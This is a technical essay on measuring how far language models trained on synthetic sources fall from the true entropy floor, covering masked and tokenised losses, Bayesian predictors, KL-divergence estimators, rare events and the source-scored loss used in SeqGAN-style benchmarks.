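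A masked model with a loss of 0.5 bits on the two-symbol chain is 0.019 bits above the correct floor, even though its loss is below the entropy rate of 0.558 bits, which no left-to-right model can go below.

Masked losses also do not sum to the surprisal of a whole sequence, because the masked probabilities do not multiply to the sequence's probability, as Jumelet and Zuidema point out. In the Even Process, an extreme case, every masked probability in a long sequence is 1, so their product is also 1, but a typical sequence of 300 symbols has a probability of about 2⁻²⁰¹.

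Jumelet and Zuidema derived a formula based on the inside-outside algorithm to find the masked floor for their grammar of 2.5 million rules. For each nonterminal that could stand directly above the blank, the algorithm computes the probability that the grammar generates that nonterminal there along with all the other words of the sentence. Dividing these probabilities by their sum gives the probability of each nonterminal given the rest of the sentence. The formula multiplies each result by the probability that the nonterminal produces a given word, and adds up the products.

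The floor also depends on the number of blanks. In 0 _ _ 0, the Even Process allows both 00 and 11, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, so each blank now has an entropy of 0.918 bits. Training usually hides several symbols at once, and the floor has to be calculated for the pattern of blanks used in the test.

### Tokenisation

Most language models read tokens, which can be characters, parts of words or whole words, and their loss is an average per token. A longer token usually carries more information, so it has a higher floor. If the original text can always be recovered from the tokens, the tokeniser does not change the total entropy of the text, only the number of pieces. It follows that

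floor per token = entropy rate per symbol × average number of symbols per token

Suppose a tokeniser cuts the two-symbol chain into pairs. A perfect model of the pairs has a loss of 1.115 bits per token, or 0.5575 bits per symbol, which is exactly the entropy rate. The flawed single-symbol model from the first section, which uses 0.8 in place of 0.9, has a loss of 0.602 bits per token. Its loss per token is lower than the perfect model's only because each of its tokens covers one symbol instead of two.

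When tokens vary in length, the loss per character (or byte) is the model's total loss over the test text divided by the number of characters (or bytes) in the text. Perplexity per character is the kth root of perplexity per token, where k is the average number of characters per token. For example, a model with a perplexity of 20 per token and an average of 4 characters per token has a perplexity of 20^(1/4) = 2.11 per character. A model with a perplexity of 30 and an average of 5 characters per token has 30^(1/5) = 1.97, so it is the better model despite its higher perplexity per token.

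The conversion fails if the tokeniser discards information. Some tokenisers replace every word outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, which is easier to predict than the word itself. Jumelet and Zuidema skipped these tokens when computing perplexities, because their models had no access to the true distribution of the original words.

A smaller error occurs when several token sequences spell the same text. With the tokens 0, 00 and 1, the text 00 can be one token or two. The model's probability for the text is the sum over both spellings, but the usual calculation counts only the spelling that the tokeniser produces. This overstates the loss if the model gives any probability to the other spelling.

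Tokenisation also changes how much context a fixed window covers. On the Even Process, a model with single-symbol tokens and a window of one token has a floor of 0.874 bits per symbol. If the tokens are pairs, the same window covers two symbols. The model then predicts the first symbol of the next pair from two symbols (0.792 bits) and the second from three (0.770 bits), so its floor is the average, 0.781 bits per symbol.

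### Parameters that change with every sequence

All the floors so far are for a source with fixed probabilities, which a model can learn in training. The experimenter can instead draw new probabilities for each sequence. The model can then learn the distribution of these probabilities in training, but it has to infer their values for a particular sequence from the sequence itself.

The best predictor is now Bayesian. It starts with the distribution from which the experimenter draws the parameters θ (the prior), updates it after each symbol, and averages the predictions of all possible parameter values:

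P(next symbol | past) = ∫ P(next symbol | past, θ) p(θ | past) dθ

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives the short proof that this prediction minimises the expected cross-entropy. The best prediction for any past is the true distribution of what follows it, and across all the sequences in the experiment, that distribution is the average above. The floor is therefore the expected entropy of the Bayesian prediction, although for some sources no feasible computation can reach it.

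The simplest example is a coin of unknown bias, with every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n tosses with k heads, the Bayesian probability that the next toss is heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For the first toss this is 1/2, so the floor is 1 bit. After one toss, the side that came up has a probability of 2/3 of coming up again, so the floor for the second toss is 0.918 bits. Two tosses are equally likely to give 0, 1 or 2 heads, and the corresponding predictions are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The floor for the third toss is the average entropy of these predictions, (0.811 + 1 + 0.811)/3 = 0.874 bits.

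| Toss | Floor (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 0.874 |
| 4 | 0.846 |
| 11 | 0.777 |
| 101 | 0.728 |
| Limit | 0.721 |

The limit is the average entropy of the coins, ∫ H(p) dp = 1/(2 ln 2) = 0.721 bits. Using it as the floor at every toss would make a perfect model appear to have an error of 0.279 bits at the first toss. The opposite mistake is to set the floor at 1 bit because half of all tosses, pooled across sequences, are heads. A model that ignores the past and always predicts 1/2 would then look perfect, although by toss 101 it is 0.272 bits above the true floor.

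### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues built several tests of this kind and called them Bayesian wind tunnels. Each sequence uses new parameters drawn from a very large set, so the model cannot succeed by memorising earlier sequences.

In one task, each sequence reveals a random one-to-one mapping among 20 symbols, one input and output at a time. Before the k-th output, 21 − k values are unused and equally likely, so the floor is log₂(21 − k) bits. It starts at 4.32 bits and falls to 1 bit when two values remain. In another task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model (HMM) with five states and five symbols. A header encodes the HMM's probabilities, so only the hidden state is unknown, and the forward algorithm gives the exact prediction.

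The main measure is the absolute difference between the entropy of the model's prediction and the entropy of the exact Bayesian prediction, averaged over positions. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters had an error of 0.003 bits on the mappings. On the HMMs, a transformer with 2.68 million parameters had an error of 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 steps and 0.029 bits at 50 steps. But in a comparison of designs, a transformer of about the same size had an HMM error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times the 20-step error above. Mamba, a newer recurrent design, had an error of 0.024 bits, and an LSTM had an error of 0.411 bits.

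*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) adds a second level of uncertainty. Each sequence uses a mapping drawn from one of two classes, which are equally likely to be chosen. In the simplest case, the mapping either shifts all 16 symbols by the same amount, wrapping around at the end, or is an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. After three observations that fit a shift, the probability of a shift is 0.995 and the floor is 0.056 bits. Someone who assumed an arbitrary mapping would calculate a floor of log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits at the same position, and a good model's loss would seem impossibly low.

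| Choice between classes | Symbols | Parameters | Entropy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift or arbitrary mapping | Fixed meaning | 2.8 million | 0.12 |
| Shift or arbitrary mapping | Fixed meaning | 152 million | 0.005 |
| Shift or arbitrary mapping | Relabelled in each sequence | 2.8 million | 1.28 |
| Shift or arbitrary mapping | Relabelled in each sequence | 316 million | 1.17 |
| Swaps in pairs or arbitrary mapping | Relabelled in each sequence | 2.8 million | 0.009 |
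| Swaps in pairs or cycles of three | Relabelled in each sequence | 2.8 million | 0.076 |
| Polynomial or arbitrary mapping | Fixed meaning | 2.8 million | 1.05–1.42 |

Relabelling made the shifts unlearnable at every size tested, even though a header gave the order of the symbols. It did no harm with swaps, because a model can recognise a swap without arithmetic, by checking whether an input has already appeared as an output.

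The difference in entropy is a weak measure of how close two predictions are. Identical predictions have equal entropy, but very different ones can too. If the exact prediction is 0.9 for heads and the model predicts 0.1, both have an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the difference is zero, but the KL divergence is 2.54 bits. The difference can also exaggerate a small error. Predicting 0.8 instead of 0.9 changes the entropy by 0.253 bits but adds only 0.053 bits to the loss.

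Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this and also report KL divergences of 0.00082 nats for new inputs in the mapping task and 0.00011 nats for the HMMs. These figures support their claim that the transformers come close to the Bayesian prediction, but they measure the divergence from the model to the exact prediction, while the gap is the divergence in the opposite direction. In the mapping task, the exact prediction gives zero probability to values already used, so a divergence in the reported direction is infinite if the model gives those values any probability at all, and a finite figure requires some rounding or cut-off.

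The HMM figures are also inconsistent with each other. Agarwal and colleagues report an average total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities) of 0.018. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence in nats, and that upper limit is 0.0074 here. Either one of the two figures is wrong or they come from different models or samples.

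The paper is also unclear about which entropy the HMM error refers to. It defines the target once as the entropy of the next symbol and once as the entropy of the hidden state. These can differ. In the simple nondeterministic source of the previous section, a 1 followed by a single 0 leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the state but 0.811 bits about the next symbol.

Dalal and colleagues give KL divergences of 0.72 to 0.99 nats for the polynomial tasks, where the model failed, but none for the tasks where it succeeded. For those, they use the probability the model gives to one class's predicted output to calculate how much weight it puts on that class. For the swaps, this weight differs from the exact value by 0.004 or less on average. A model with the right entropy but more weight on the wrong class would fail this check. A more direct test would be to measure the gap itself by subtracting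 the exact floor from the model's ordinary loss at each position.

They also gave the swap task to general-purpose chat models, without training them on it. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an entropy error of 0.60 bits and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.55, against 0.011 for their own small model on the same symbols. Dalal and colleagues warn that these results are not directly comparable, partly because they had to estimate the chat models' probabilities from samples or from the five likeliest tokens. The floor also differs because the prompt stated that the mapping was one-to-one, but not that half of the mappings consisted of swaps. The small model could learn this proportion from its training data. A perfect Bayesian reasoner with only the prompt would have to start from some other prior, so its entropy would differ from the supposedly exact value.

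## True cross-entropy and held-out loss

The true cross-entropy of a model is its expected loss over everything the source can produce. Nobody can test a model on all of that, so experimenters report the held-out loss, which is the average over one finite test set. *Finding Concept-specific Biases in Form–Meaning Associations* (2021) gives the usual justification, which is that by the law of large numbers the average converges to the true cross-entropy as the number of test samples goes to infinity. The law does not specify how many samples are enough. That question now matters outside research papers too, because OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed perplexity as a metric for comparing AI developers and informing shared safety standards, as Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

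### Four ways to get the gap

The methods differ most when the gap is small. For example, a model of the earlier two-symbol chain might estimate the probability that a 0 follows a 0 as 0.89 instead of the true 0.9, and get everything else right.

One can calculate this model's gap without any test data, by summing over contexts. After a 0, the divergence is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.89) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.11) = 0.00076 bits

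and after a 1 it is zero. Five sixths of the symbols are 0s, so the gap is 0.00063 bits per symbol.

The sum is this short only because, in both the model and the source, the next symbol's probability depends on the preceding symbol alone. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that efficient algorithms also exist for some pairs of deterministic automata but should not be expected for transformers. With a transformer, the sum has to cover every distinct past. Binary sequences of 20 symbols have about a million pasts, which is manageable, but each further symbol doubles the number, so longer sequences require sampling.

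The simplest sampling method is to subtract the known entropy from the held-out loss, as Someya and colleagues did with their automata. The result can be negative, although the true gap cannot, because a test set can be easier than average. Suppose that only 9.9 per cent of the 0s in a test set are followed by a 1, instead of 10 per cent. With 100,000 test symbols, a deviation of this size is quite ordinary. The model's loss after a 0 is then

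0.901 × 0.1681 + 0.099 × 3.1844 = 0.4667 bits

which is below the source's entropy of 0.4690 bits after a 0, even though the model is wrong.

On the same test set, the source's own probabilities have a loss of 0.4658 bits after a 0, so they also beat the entropy. If we compare the model with this figure, the difference is positive again, at 0.0009 bits. This comparison is the paired average. For each test symbol, it takes the logarithm of the source's probability divided by the model's:

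paired average = (1/n) Σₜ log₂ [P(xₜ | past) / Q(xₜ | past)]

The two methods are related by

held-out loss − entropy = paired average + (source's loss on the test set − entropy)

The term in brackets does not depend on the model. It averages out to zero over many test sets, but subtraction leaves it as noise in the result from any one test set. With a million test symbols, its standard deviation is 0.0011 bits, nearly twice the gap, so subtraction gives a negative result about 28 per cent of the time.

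The experimenter can also compute the paired average without knowing the entropy. This is useful for hidden Markov models, ambiguous grammars and neural sources, where the experimenter can compute exact next-symbol probabilities but usually has no formula for the entropy.

The paired average can still be negative. In the example, this happens whenever more than 10.49 per cent of the 0s in the test set are followed by a 1. Amini and colleagues remove this remaining source of luck with a standard statistical technique, Rao–Blackwellization. At each past in the test set, they compute the full divergence between the two next-symbol distributions, instead of the log-ratio for the one symbol that happened to come next:

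(1/n) Σₜ Σₓ P(x | pastₜ) log₂ [P(x | pastₜ) / Q(x | pastₜ)]

The test set now supplies only the pasts. No term can be negative. The extra computation is small because a language model already computes its whole next-symbol distribution. In the example, every past that ends in 0 contributes exactly 0.00076 bits and every other past contributes nothing, so the only uncertainty is in the share of pasts that end in 0.

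The table gives the number of test symbols at which the gap equals two standard errors. If the terms were independent with standard deviation σ, this number would be 4σ²/gap².

| Method | Standard deviation of one term (bits) | Symbols needed if terms were independent | Symbols needed with serial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss minus entropy | 0.849 | 7.2 million | 11.8 million |
| Paired average | 0.042 | 17,800 | 18,100 |
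| Exact divergence at each past | 0.0003 | 1 | 2 |

Serial correlation makes subtraction less reliable because high-loss symbols come in clusters. The model's loss is 3.18 bits on a 1 that follows a 0, and 1 bit on the next symbol, which is nearly twice the average. An experimenter who treats the symbols as independent will therefore report error bars that are too narrow. A simple remedy is to average the loss over each test sequence and compute the standard error from the spread of those averages, since the sequences are independent.

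The method in the last row looks better here than it would for a trained network, because this model makes only one kind of error. A network makes different errors after different pasts, and the test set has to include enough of those pasts. Even for this model, the method needs about 4,700 symbols to reach a standard error of 1 per cent of the gap. The paired average would need 45 million, and subtraction would need 29 billion.

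The advantage of pairing over subtraction grows as the model improves. When the model is close to the source, the variance of the log-ratio (in nats) is about twice the gap, so pairing requires a number of symbols roughly equal to 8 divided by the gap in nats, and halving the gap doubles that number. With subtraction, the variance hardly changes as the model improves, so halving the gap quadruples the number of symbols required.

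A betting argument also shows why the paired average needs so little data. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (Williams, 2026) treats one model as a gambler who bets on each observation at odds set by another. With the best betting strategy, each step multiplies the gambler's wealth by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, so the logarithm of the wealth grows at the rate of the expected log-ratio. If the model that sets the odds is correct, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 times its starting amount is at most 5 per cent. We can therefore reject that model at the 5 per cent level as soon as the wealth reaches that amount, without fixing the sample size in advance. In Williams's recordings of brain cells, a model of one strongly tuned cell beats a constant-rate baseline after about 120 milliseconds of held-out data.

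In a synthetic test, a gambler can bet using the source's true probabilities, at prices set by the trained model's probabilities. The gambler's expected log-wealth then grows per symbol by exactly the gap between the model's true cross-entropy and the source's entropy. For the chain, the gap is 0.00063 bits per symbol, so expected log-wealth reaches log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits after 4.32/0.00063, or about 6,800, symbols.

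### A limit to the variance guarantee

Amini and colleagues state that their estimator's variance is never higher than that of the paired average. This is true for a single position in a string, but not always for whole strings. In one counterexample, the source produces "a" or "bc" with probability 1/2 each, and the model gives probability 1/3 to each of "a", "bc" and "bd". The log-ratio is log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 bits for both of the source's strings, so the paired average is exact after a single string and has zero variance. Their estimator adds up the exact divergences at successive positions, which gives 0.085 bits for "a" and 1.085 bits for "bc". These values have the correct average, but their variance is above zero.

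The guarantee fails because a symbol's log-ratio can offset the errors that follow it. At the first position, the model assigns too little probability to a and too much to b, so the log-ratio is 0.585 bits for a and −0.415 bits for b. After b, the model wrongly assigns half its probability to d, which adds exactly 1 bit and makes the total for "bc" equal to that for "a". Averaging over the next symbol at each position removes this cancellation. Such exact cancellation is probably rare in trained models, and Amini and colleagues found that averaging substantially reduced variance when they compared GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews. Experimenters can easily check their own case, since both estimates come from the same test sequences.

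### Schulman's three estimators

Sometimes an experimenter has stored only the probabilities of the symbols that actually occurred, so computing the full divergence at each past is impossible. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators for this situation, and many reinforcement-learning programs for language models now use them. Let x be a sample from the source and r = Q(x)/P(x) the model's probability divided by the source's. With natural logarithms, the estimators are averages of the following terms:

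| Estimator | Term for one sample | Unbiased? | Can be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | −ln r | Yes | Yes |
| k₂ | ½ (ln r)² | No | No |
| k₃ | (r − 1) − ln r | Yes, with a condition on the model | No |

The first estimator, k₁, is the paired average. k₂ is useful because each sample measures how far apart the two probabilities are, whichever is larger, so the estimate does not rely on positive and negative terms cancelling. The expected value of k₂ is not the KL divergence, but the two agree to second order when the distributions are close.

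Schulman adds r − 1 to k₁ to get k₃. The expected value of r is Σ P(x) × Q(x)/P(x) = Σ Q(x) = 1, so adding r − 1 does not change the average. No term can be negative, because ln r ≤ r − 1, the inequality used to prove Gibbs' inequality.

Schulman tested all three estimators on pairs of normal distributions with a known divergence. When the divergence was 0.005 nats, k₂ was off by 0.2 per cent, and the standard deviation of a single term was 20 times the divergence for k₁ and 1.42 times for k₂ and k₃. When the divergence was 0.5 nats, k₂ was 25 per cent too high, and the standard deviations were 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the divergence for k₁, k₂ and k₃ respectively. For the model with the 0.89 error, k₂ is 2.8 per cent too low. The k₃ estimator is exact on average, and its standard error falls to half the gap within a few dozen symbols.

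*Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?* (Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues, 2026) uses k₂ to compare trained models with known distributions over numbers written out in words. The paper calls k₂ an unbiased estimator and cites Schulman, but he describes it as biased in the cited note and recommends k₃, which is unbiased. The mistake matters most for the paper's largest result, a divergence of 24.86 for a binomial distribution. The paired average, which is an unbiased estimate, was at most √(2 × 24.86) = 7.05 on the same samples, because the average of a set of numbers can't exceed the square root of the average of their squares. The published figure is therefore at least 3.5 times the paired average.

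However, k₃ is also biased for the many synthetic sources whose strict rules make some outcomes impossible. It is unbiased only if the model's probabilities for the possible outcomes add up to 1, a condition that Amini and colleagues mention in a footnote. Otherwise k₃ is too low, in nats, by the total probability that the model gives to impossible outcomes. In state B of the Even Process, for example, the next symbol is always a 1. If a model gives that 1 a probability of 0.9, the true divergence is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats, but k₃ is 0.105 − 0.1 = 0.005 nats, which misses 95 per cent of the error.

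The variance of k₃ can also be far higher than that of k₁. Suppose one of two outcomes has a true probability of 0.001 and the model gives it 0.5. The standard deviation of a single term is 0.22 nats for k₁ and 15.6 nats for k₃, because r equals 500 for the rare outcome. Computing r for whole sequences instead of single symbols causes a similar problem. For the chain and the model with the 0.89 error, r over a sequence of 10,000 symbols has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 88.

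Finally, the samples have to come from the right distribution. The documentation of PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a ready-made version of k₃, warns that the estimate is unbiased only if the scored tokens came from the distribution the user names as the sampling one. Otherwise, the result is still non-negative and looks plausible, but it estimates neither of the two KL divergences. An experimenter who generated the test sequences at a lower temperature than the source's would get this kind of invalid result without any warning.

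When the full distributions are available, computing the exact divergence at each past avoids the bias of k₂ and the support condition of k₃, so there is little reason to use either estimator.

### Rare events

So far the variance of each term has been finite. This fails if a model gives probability zero to a string that the source produces once in a million times, because the model's true cross-entropy is then infinite. But a test set of 10,000 strings has a 99 per cent chance, (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, of not containing that string, in which case the held-out loss is finite and may look excellent. The experimenter would need about 3 million test strings for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the string at least once.

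Training stops a model from giving zero probability to strings in the training set, because, as Cotterell and colleagues point out, the training loss would then be infinite. It doesn't stop the model from giving zero probability to strings missing from the training set. For example, after n tosses of a coin there is always some chance that only one side has come up, in which case a plain frequency count gives the other side a probability of zero. The count's expected divergence is therefore infinite for every n. The Bayesian prediction of the previous section, (k + 1)/(n + 2), avoids this because it is never zero.

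Neural networks rarely produce exact zeros, because their output layer gives every symbol some positive probability. Zeros do appear if the model is scored with the cut-offs common in text generation, such as keeping only the 50 most likely symbols. Very small probabilities have a limited effect on the divergence. If the model gives the one-in-a-million string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the string adds 10⁻⁶ × (1,000 − 20) = 0.00098 bits to the divergence per string. This would be negligible in most experiments, but it could be much of the total divergence when the strings are short and the model is nearly perfect.

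In *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) prove that KL divergence is not weakly evaluable. They call a measure weakly evaluable if some score, computed from a model and a large enough sample, can with high probability rank any two models correctly up to a constant factor and a small additive error. The required sample size may depend on the desired accuracy and confidence, but not on the source.

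Two models, A and B, might assign the same probability to every string except s and t. A gives s a probability of zero and t a small positive probability, and B does the reverse. If the source produces s once in a million strings and never produces t, A's divergence from the source is infinite. If the source produces t at that rate and never produces s, B's is infinite. A held-out sample of 10,000 strings will probably contain neither s nor t, in which case both models have the same loss and the sample can't be used to tell which is worse.

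Measures with a limited range behave better. For total variation distance, which is at most 1, Aiyer and colleagues show that a suitable score can rank models up to a factor of 3 and that no smaller factor is possible.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows the source only through samples, but with a synthetic source the experimenter can look up the probabilities of s and t directly. Computing the exact divergence at each past uses some of this knowledge. If the source can emit a symbol with probability one in a million after a common past, and the model gives that symbol zero probability, the exact calculation returns infinity the first time the past occurs, while the paired average would probably need about a million visits to do the same. The exact calculation doesn't help with pasts that are rare. For those, the experimenter can deliberately generate test sequences that pass through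 the rare states, and weight the results by how often the source would produce those sequences.

### Putting a limit on the loss

One can also change the model so that no symbol can cost too much. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) mixes the model's prediction with a small amount of the uniform distribution, a method it takes from Lotfi and colleagues:

Q̃(x | past) = (1 − α) Q(x | past) + α/V

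Here V is the number of symbols and α is a small constant. The loss on any symbol is now at most log₂(V/α) bits. With 1,024 symbols and α = 0.01, the limit is 16.6 bits.

When there is a limit on the loss per symbol, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent quantities with a limited range, can guarantee the accuracy of the held-out loss. About 5 million independent test sequences are enough to bring it within 0.01 bits per symbol of the true value with 95 per cent probability, for any source and any model with the same limit. Most tests will need far less data than this worst case.

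The guarantee applies to the altered model, whose loss can be higher than the original's by up to −log₂(1 − α), or 0.0145 bits per symbol for α = 0.01. If the gap is smaller than that, α has to be smaller too. The limit grows only logarithmically as α shrinks, so reducing α to 0.0001 raises the limit from 16.6 to 23.3 bits and lowers the maximum increase in loss to 0.00014 bits per symbol.

*CELEUS* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating language models with fewer labelled examples, skips the alteration in its cross-entropy experiments and uses the largest loss in the test data as the limit. Its intervals missed the target less than 5 per cent of the time in all the configurations shown, but the paper presents this as an empirical comparison and does not claim its usual guarantee. This caution is justified because losses outside the test data may be larger.

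### Infinite entropy

Even a perfect model can have an infinite true cross-entropy, if the source's entropy is infinite. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) gives an example with a single letter. The source produces a string of t letters, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probability

p(t) = 1/log₂(t + 1) − 1/log₂(t + 2)

When we add these probabilities, each subtracted term cancels the first term of the next probability, leaving only 1/log₂ 2 = 1. The probabilities therefore form a proper distribution, and every string ends. By the same cancellation, the probability that a string has at least t letters is 1/log₂(t + 1). This falls so slowly that one string in ten has at least 1,023 letters, and one in a hundred has at least 2¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 10³⁰.

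The entropy is infinite. Since p(t) gets smaller as t grows, the first t probabilities are all at least p(t). They add up to at most 1, so p(t) is at most 1/t. The surprisal of a string with t letters is therefore at least log₂ t, and the entropy is at least the average of log₂ t. For large t, p(t) is proportional to 1/(t (ln t)²), so the terms of this average are proportional to 1/(t ln t), and their sum grows without limit.

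Any finite sample from this source gives a finite estimate of the entropy, with no sign that the true value is infinite. The entropy cannot be subtracted from the true cross-entropy, because both are infinite. The paired average still works, and for a perfect model it is exactly zero on every sample.

A source with finite entropy can cause similar trouble. If a source produces a million fair coin tosses once in a million times and is otherwise completely predictable, the rare case contributes 1 bit to the entropy per string, but 10,000 samples will probably miss it. *Shannon Entropy Estimation in ∞-Alphabets from Convergence Results* (2017) describes the general problem. When infinitely many outcomes are possible, an arbitrarily small change in their probabilities can cause a large change in the entropy. For any estimator and any sample size, the expected squared error can be arbitrarily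 large, even if the source has finite entropy.

Experimenters can rule out infinite entropy by keeping the mean string length μ finite. With K symbols and an end marker, the next symbol has entropy at most log₂(K + 1), so a string has entropy at most (μ + 1) log₂(K + 1). Someya and colleagues assume that mean length and entropy are both finite, but for a finite alphabet the first assumption implies the second. Their automata stop with a fixed probability at every step, so both are finite by construction.

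## Scoring the model's own output with the source

In all the tests so far, the source produces the sequences and the model scores them. A known source also allows the reverse, in which the model generates sequences and the source scores them. The result is the source-scored loss, the average negative log-probability that the source assigns to the model's output:

H(Q, P) = −Σ Q(x) log P(x)

The reverse test detects when a model generates sequences that are very unlikely under the source, which the ordinary loss barely penalises. Suppose a model of the two-symbol chain reproduces the source perfectly in half of its sequences and tosses a fair coin for every symbol in the other half. It gives every sequence at least half of its true probability, so its gap is at most 1 bit per sequence, or 0.001 bits per symbol for sequences of 1,000 symbols. The source-scored loss is 0.963 bits per symbol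 on the model's whole output, against 0.5575 bits on the source's own sequences. On the coin-toss sequences alone, it is 1.369 bits per symbol.

### The term that the score leaves out

The identity that splits the cross-entropy into entropy and divergence still holds when P and Q change places:

H(Q, P) = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P)

The last term is the reverse KL divergence, from the model to the source, and it is what the reverse test ought to measure:

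reverse KL = source-scored loss − the model's own entropy

When we score a model's output with the source, the entropy to subtract from the cross-entropy is the model's own, so a model can improve its score just by producing less varied output. In ordinary testing, the entropy to subtract is the source's, which is the same for every model and so cancels when two models are compared.

A generator that prints only 0s is the extreme case. In the source, a 0 follows another 0 with probability 0.9, so this generator scores −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits per symbol, far better than the source's own output. The table compares it with other generators for the same chain. The last column shows the ordinary gap, from the source to the model.

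| Generator | Source-scored loss (bits) | Own entropy (bits) | Reverse KL (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source itself | 0.558 | 0.558 | 0 | 0 |
| The source at temperature 2 | 0.963 | 0.874 | 0.089 | 0.087 |
| The source at temperature 0.5 | 0.210 | 0.117 | 0.093 | 0.152 |
| Only 0s | 0.152 | 0 | 0.152 | Infinite |
| Ten 0s and two 1s, repeated | 0.558 | 0 | 0.558 | Infinite |

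The reverse KL is never negative, so the source-scored loss is always at least as large as the model's entropy. If that loss is below the source's entropy, the model's output must be less varied than the source's.

A score at or above the source's entropy doesn't show whether the model matches the source. The generator in the last row of the table repeats ten 0s followed by two 1s, so its output is completely predictable. In each cycle of twelve symbols, nine 0s follow a 0 at 0.152 bits each, one 1 follows a 0 at 3.322 bits, and two symbols follow a 1 at 1 bit each. The total is 6.690 bits, or 0.5575 per symbol. This equals the source's entropy exactly, because the generator makes each kind of transition as often as the source does.

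A model that generates one symbol at a time already calculates the probability of each symbol it draws, so averaging −log Q over the generated sequences estimates the missing term, the model's entropy, with almost no extra computation. The paired average and the exact divergence at each past, from the previous section, also work with P and Q exchanged. Q must be the distribution the sampler actually used, after any change of temperature or cut-off. The result is infinite if the model ever generates something the source cannot produce, such as 010 in a test on the Even Process.

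### SeqGAN and its critics

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) made the source-scored loss a common benchmark with *SeqGAN*. Their source was an LSTM with random weights, which generated 10,000 training sequences of 20 symbols. They wanted to test a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated sequences from real ones while another, the generator, learns to fool it. They reasoned that people judge a generator by reading its output and that the source could replace the human reader, so they called the source-scored loss "a perfect evaluation metric".

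Each generator produced 100,000 sequences for scoring:

| Generator | Source-scored loss |
|---|---|
| Random symbols | 10.310 |
| Ordinary next-symbol training | 9.038 |
| Scheduled sampling, which mixes the model's own symbols into its training input | 8.985 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for overlap with the training data | 8.946 |
| SeqGAN | 8.736 |

The paper's formula sums the loss over the 20 symbols, but the published figures must be averages per symbol. Even with an alphabet of two, 20 random symbols have an entropy of 13.9 nats, and the summed score cannot be lower than that.

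Yu and colleagues reported neither the entropy of the generators nor the score of the source's own sequences. *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later used the published source to score the training set, which the source had generated, and reported an average of 5.750. SeqGAN's improvement over ordinary training therefore closed less than a tenth of the gap to the source's own score. Later GANs came closer, with 8.247 for RankGAN, 7.038 for LeakGAN and 6.913 for the new method in that paper. Because all of these scores are above 5.750, they don't show on their own how much of the improvement came from lost variety.

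Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, beat every published GAN on this benchmark by lowering the temperature of an ordinarily trained model to 0.4. The model's score improved from 9.40 at temperature 1 to 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001, where a model almost always picks the most likely symbol and so keeps producing nearly the same sequence. They called the benchmark "entirely blind to diversity". If the source was the same one, as their description suggests, the two low-temperature scores are below its entropy, so those outputs were certainly less varied than the source's.

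To fix this, they ran each generator at several temperatures and plotted the source-scored loss against the ordinary loss on test sequences from the source. The ordinary loss rises steeply when a generator stops producing some of the source's sequences. They tried 300 settings for their own GAN and 50 for the ordinary model, but the ordinary model still did better over the whole range. On the synthetic source, only cooperative training, which doesn't use reinforcement learning, did equally well. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) also found ordinary training best with measures that cover both quality and variety. Tuan and Lee (2018) were more favourable to GANs in *Improving Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Networks by Stepwise Evaluation*. They measured both directions of the divergence on a synthetic task and reported a better balance for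 their own variant than for earlier ones.

Some later papers add the two losses together. *Improved Training of Mixture-of-Experts Language GANs* (2023) reports sums of 15.02 for ordinary training, 15.00 for SeqGAN and 15.01 for RankGAN on sequences of 20 symbols. These are the best sums each model reached, and for the GANs they do not match the separate losses in the same table. SeqGAN's losses of 8.63 and 6.61 add up to 15.24, and RankGAN's 8.42 and 7.14 add up to 15.56. On these figures, both GANs did better than ordinary training on their own sequences, but worse by a larger margin on the source's.

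The sum of the two cross-entropies is also a flawed measure because it includes the model's entropy. For the two-symbol chain, the source's own sum is 2 × 0.5575 = 1.115 bits. At temperature 0.5 the sum is 0.210 + 0.710 = 0.920 bits, so the cooled chain gets a better (lower) score than the source. Subtracting both entropies fixes this by leaving the sum of the two divergences, which is 0.246 bits for the cooled chain and zero for the source.

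### Generative perplexity

Real text has no known source, so researchers score generated text with a pretrained language model, usually GPT-2 Large. Generative perplexity is the exponential of the pretrained model's average loss, in nats per token, on the generated text. It has become the standard score for diffusion language models, which start from noise or blanks and fill in or revise many positions at a time. The exact probability that a diffusion model assigns to a text usually takes too much computation to calculate, so researchers can't use the ordinary loss or the easy estimate of the model's entropy.

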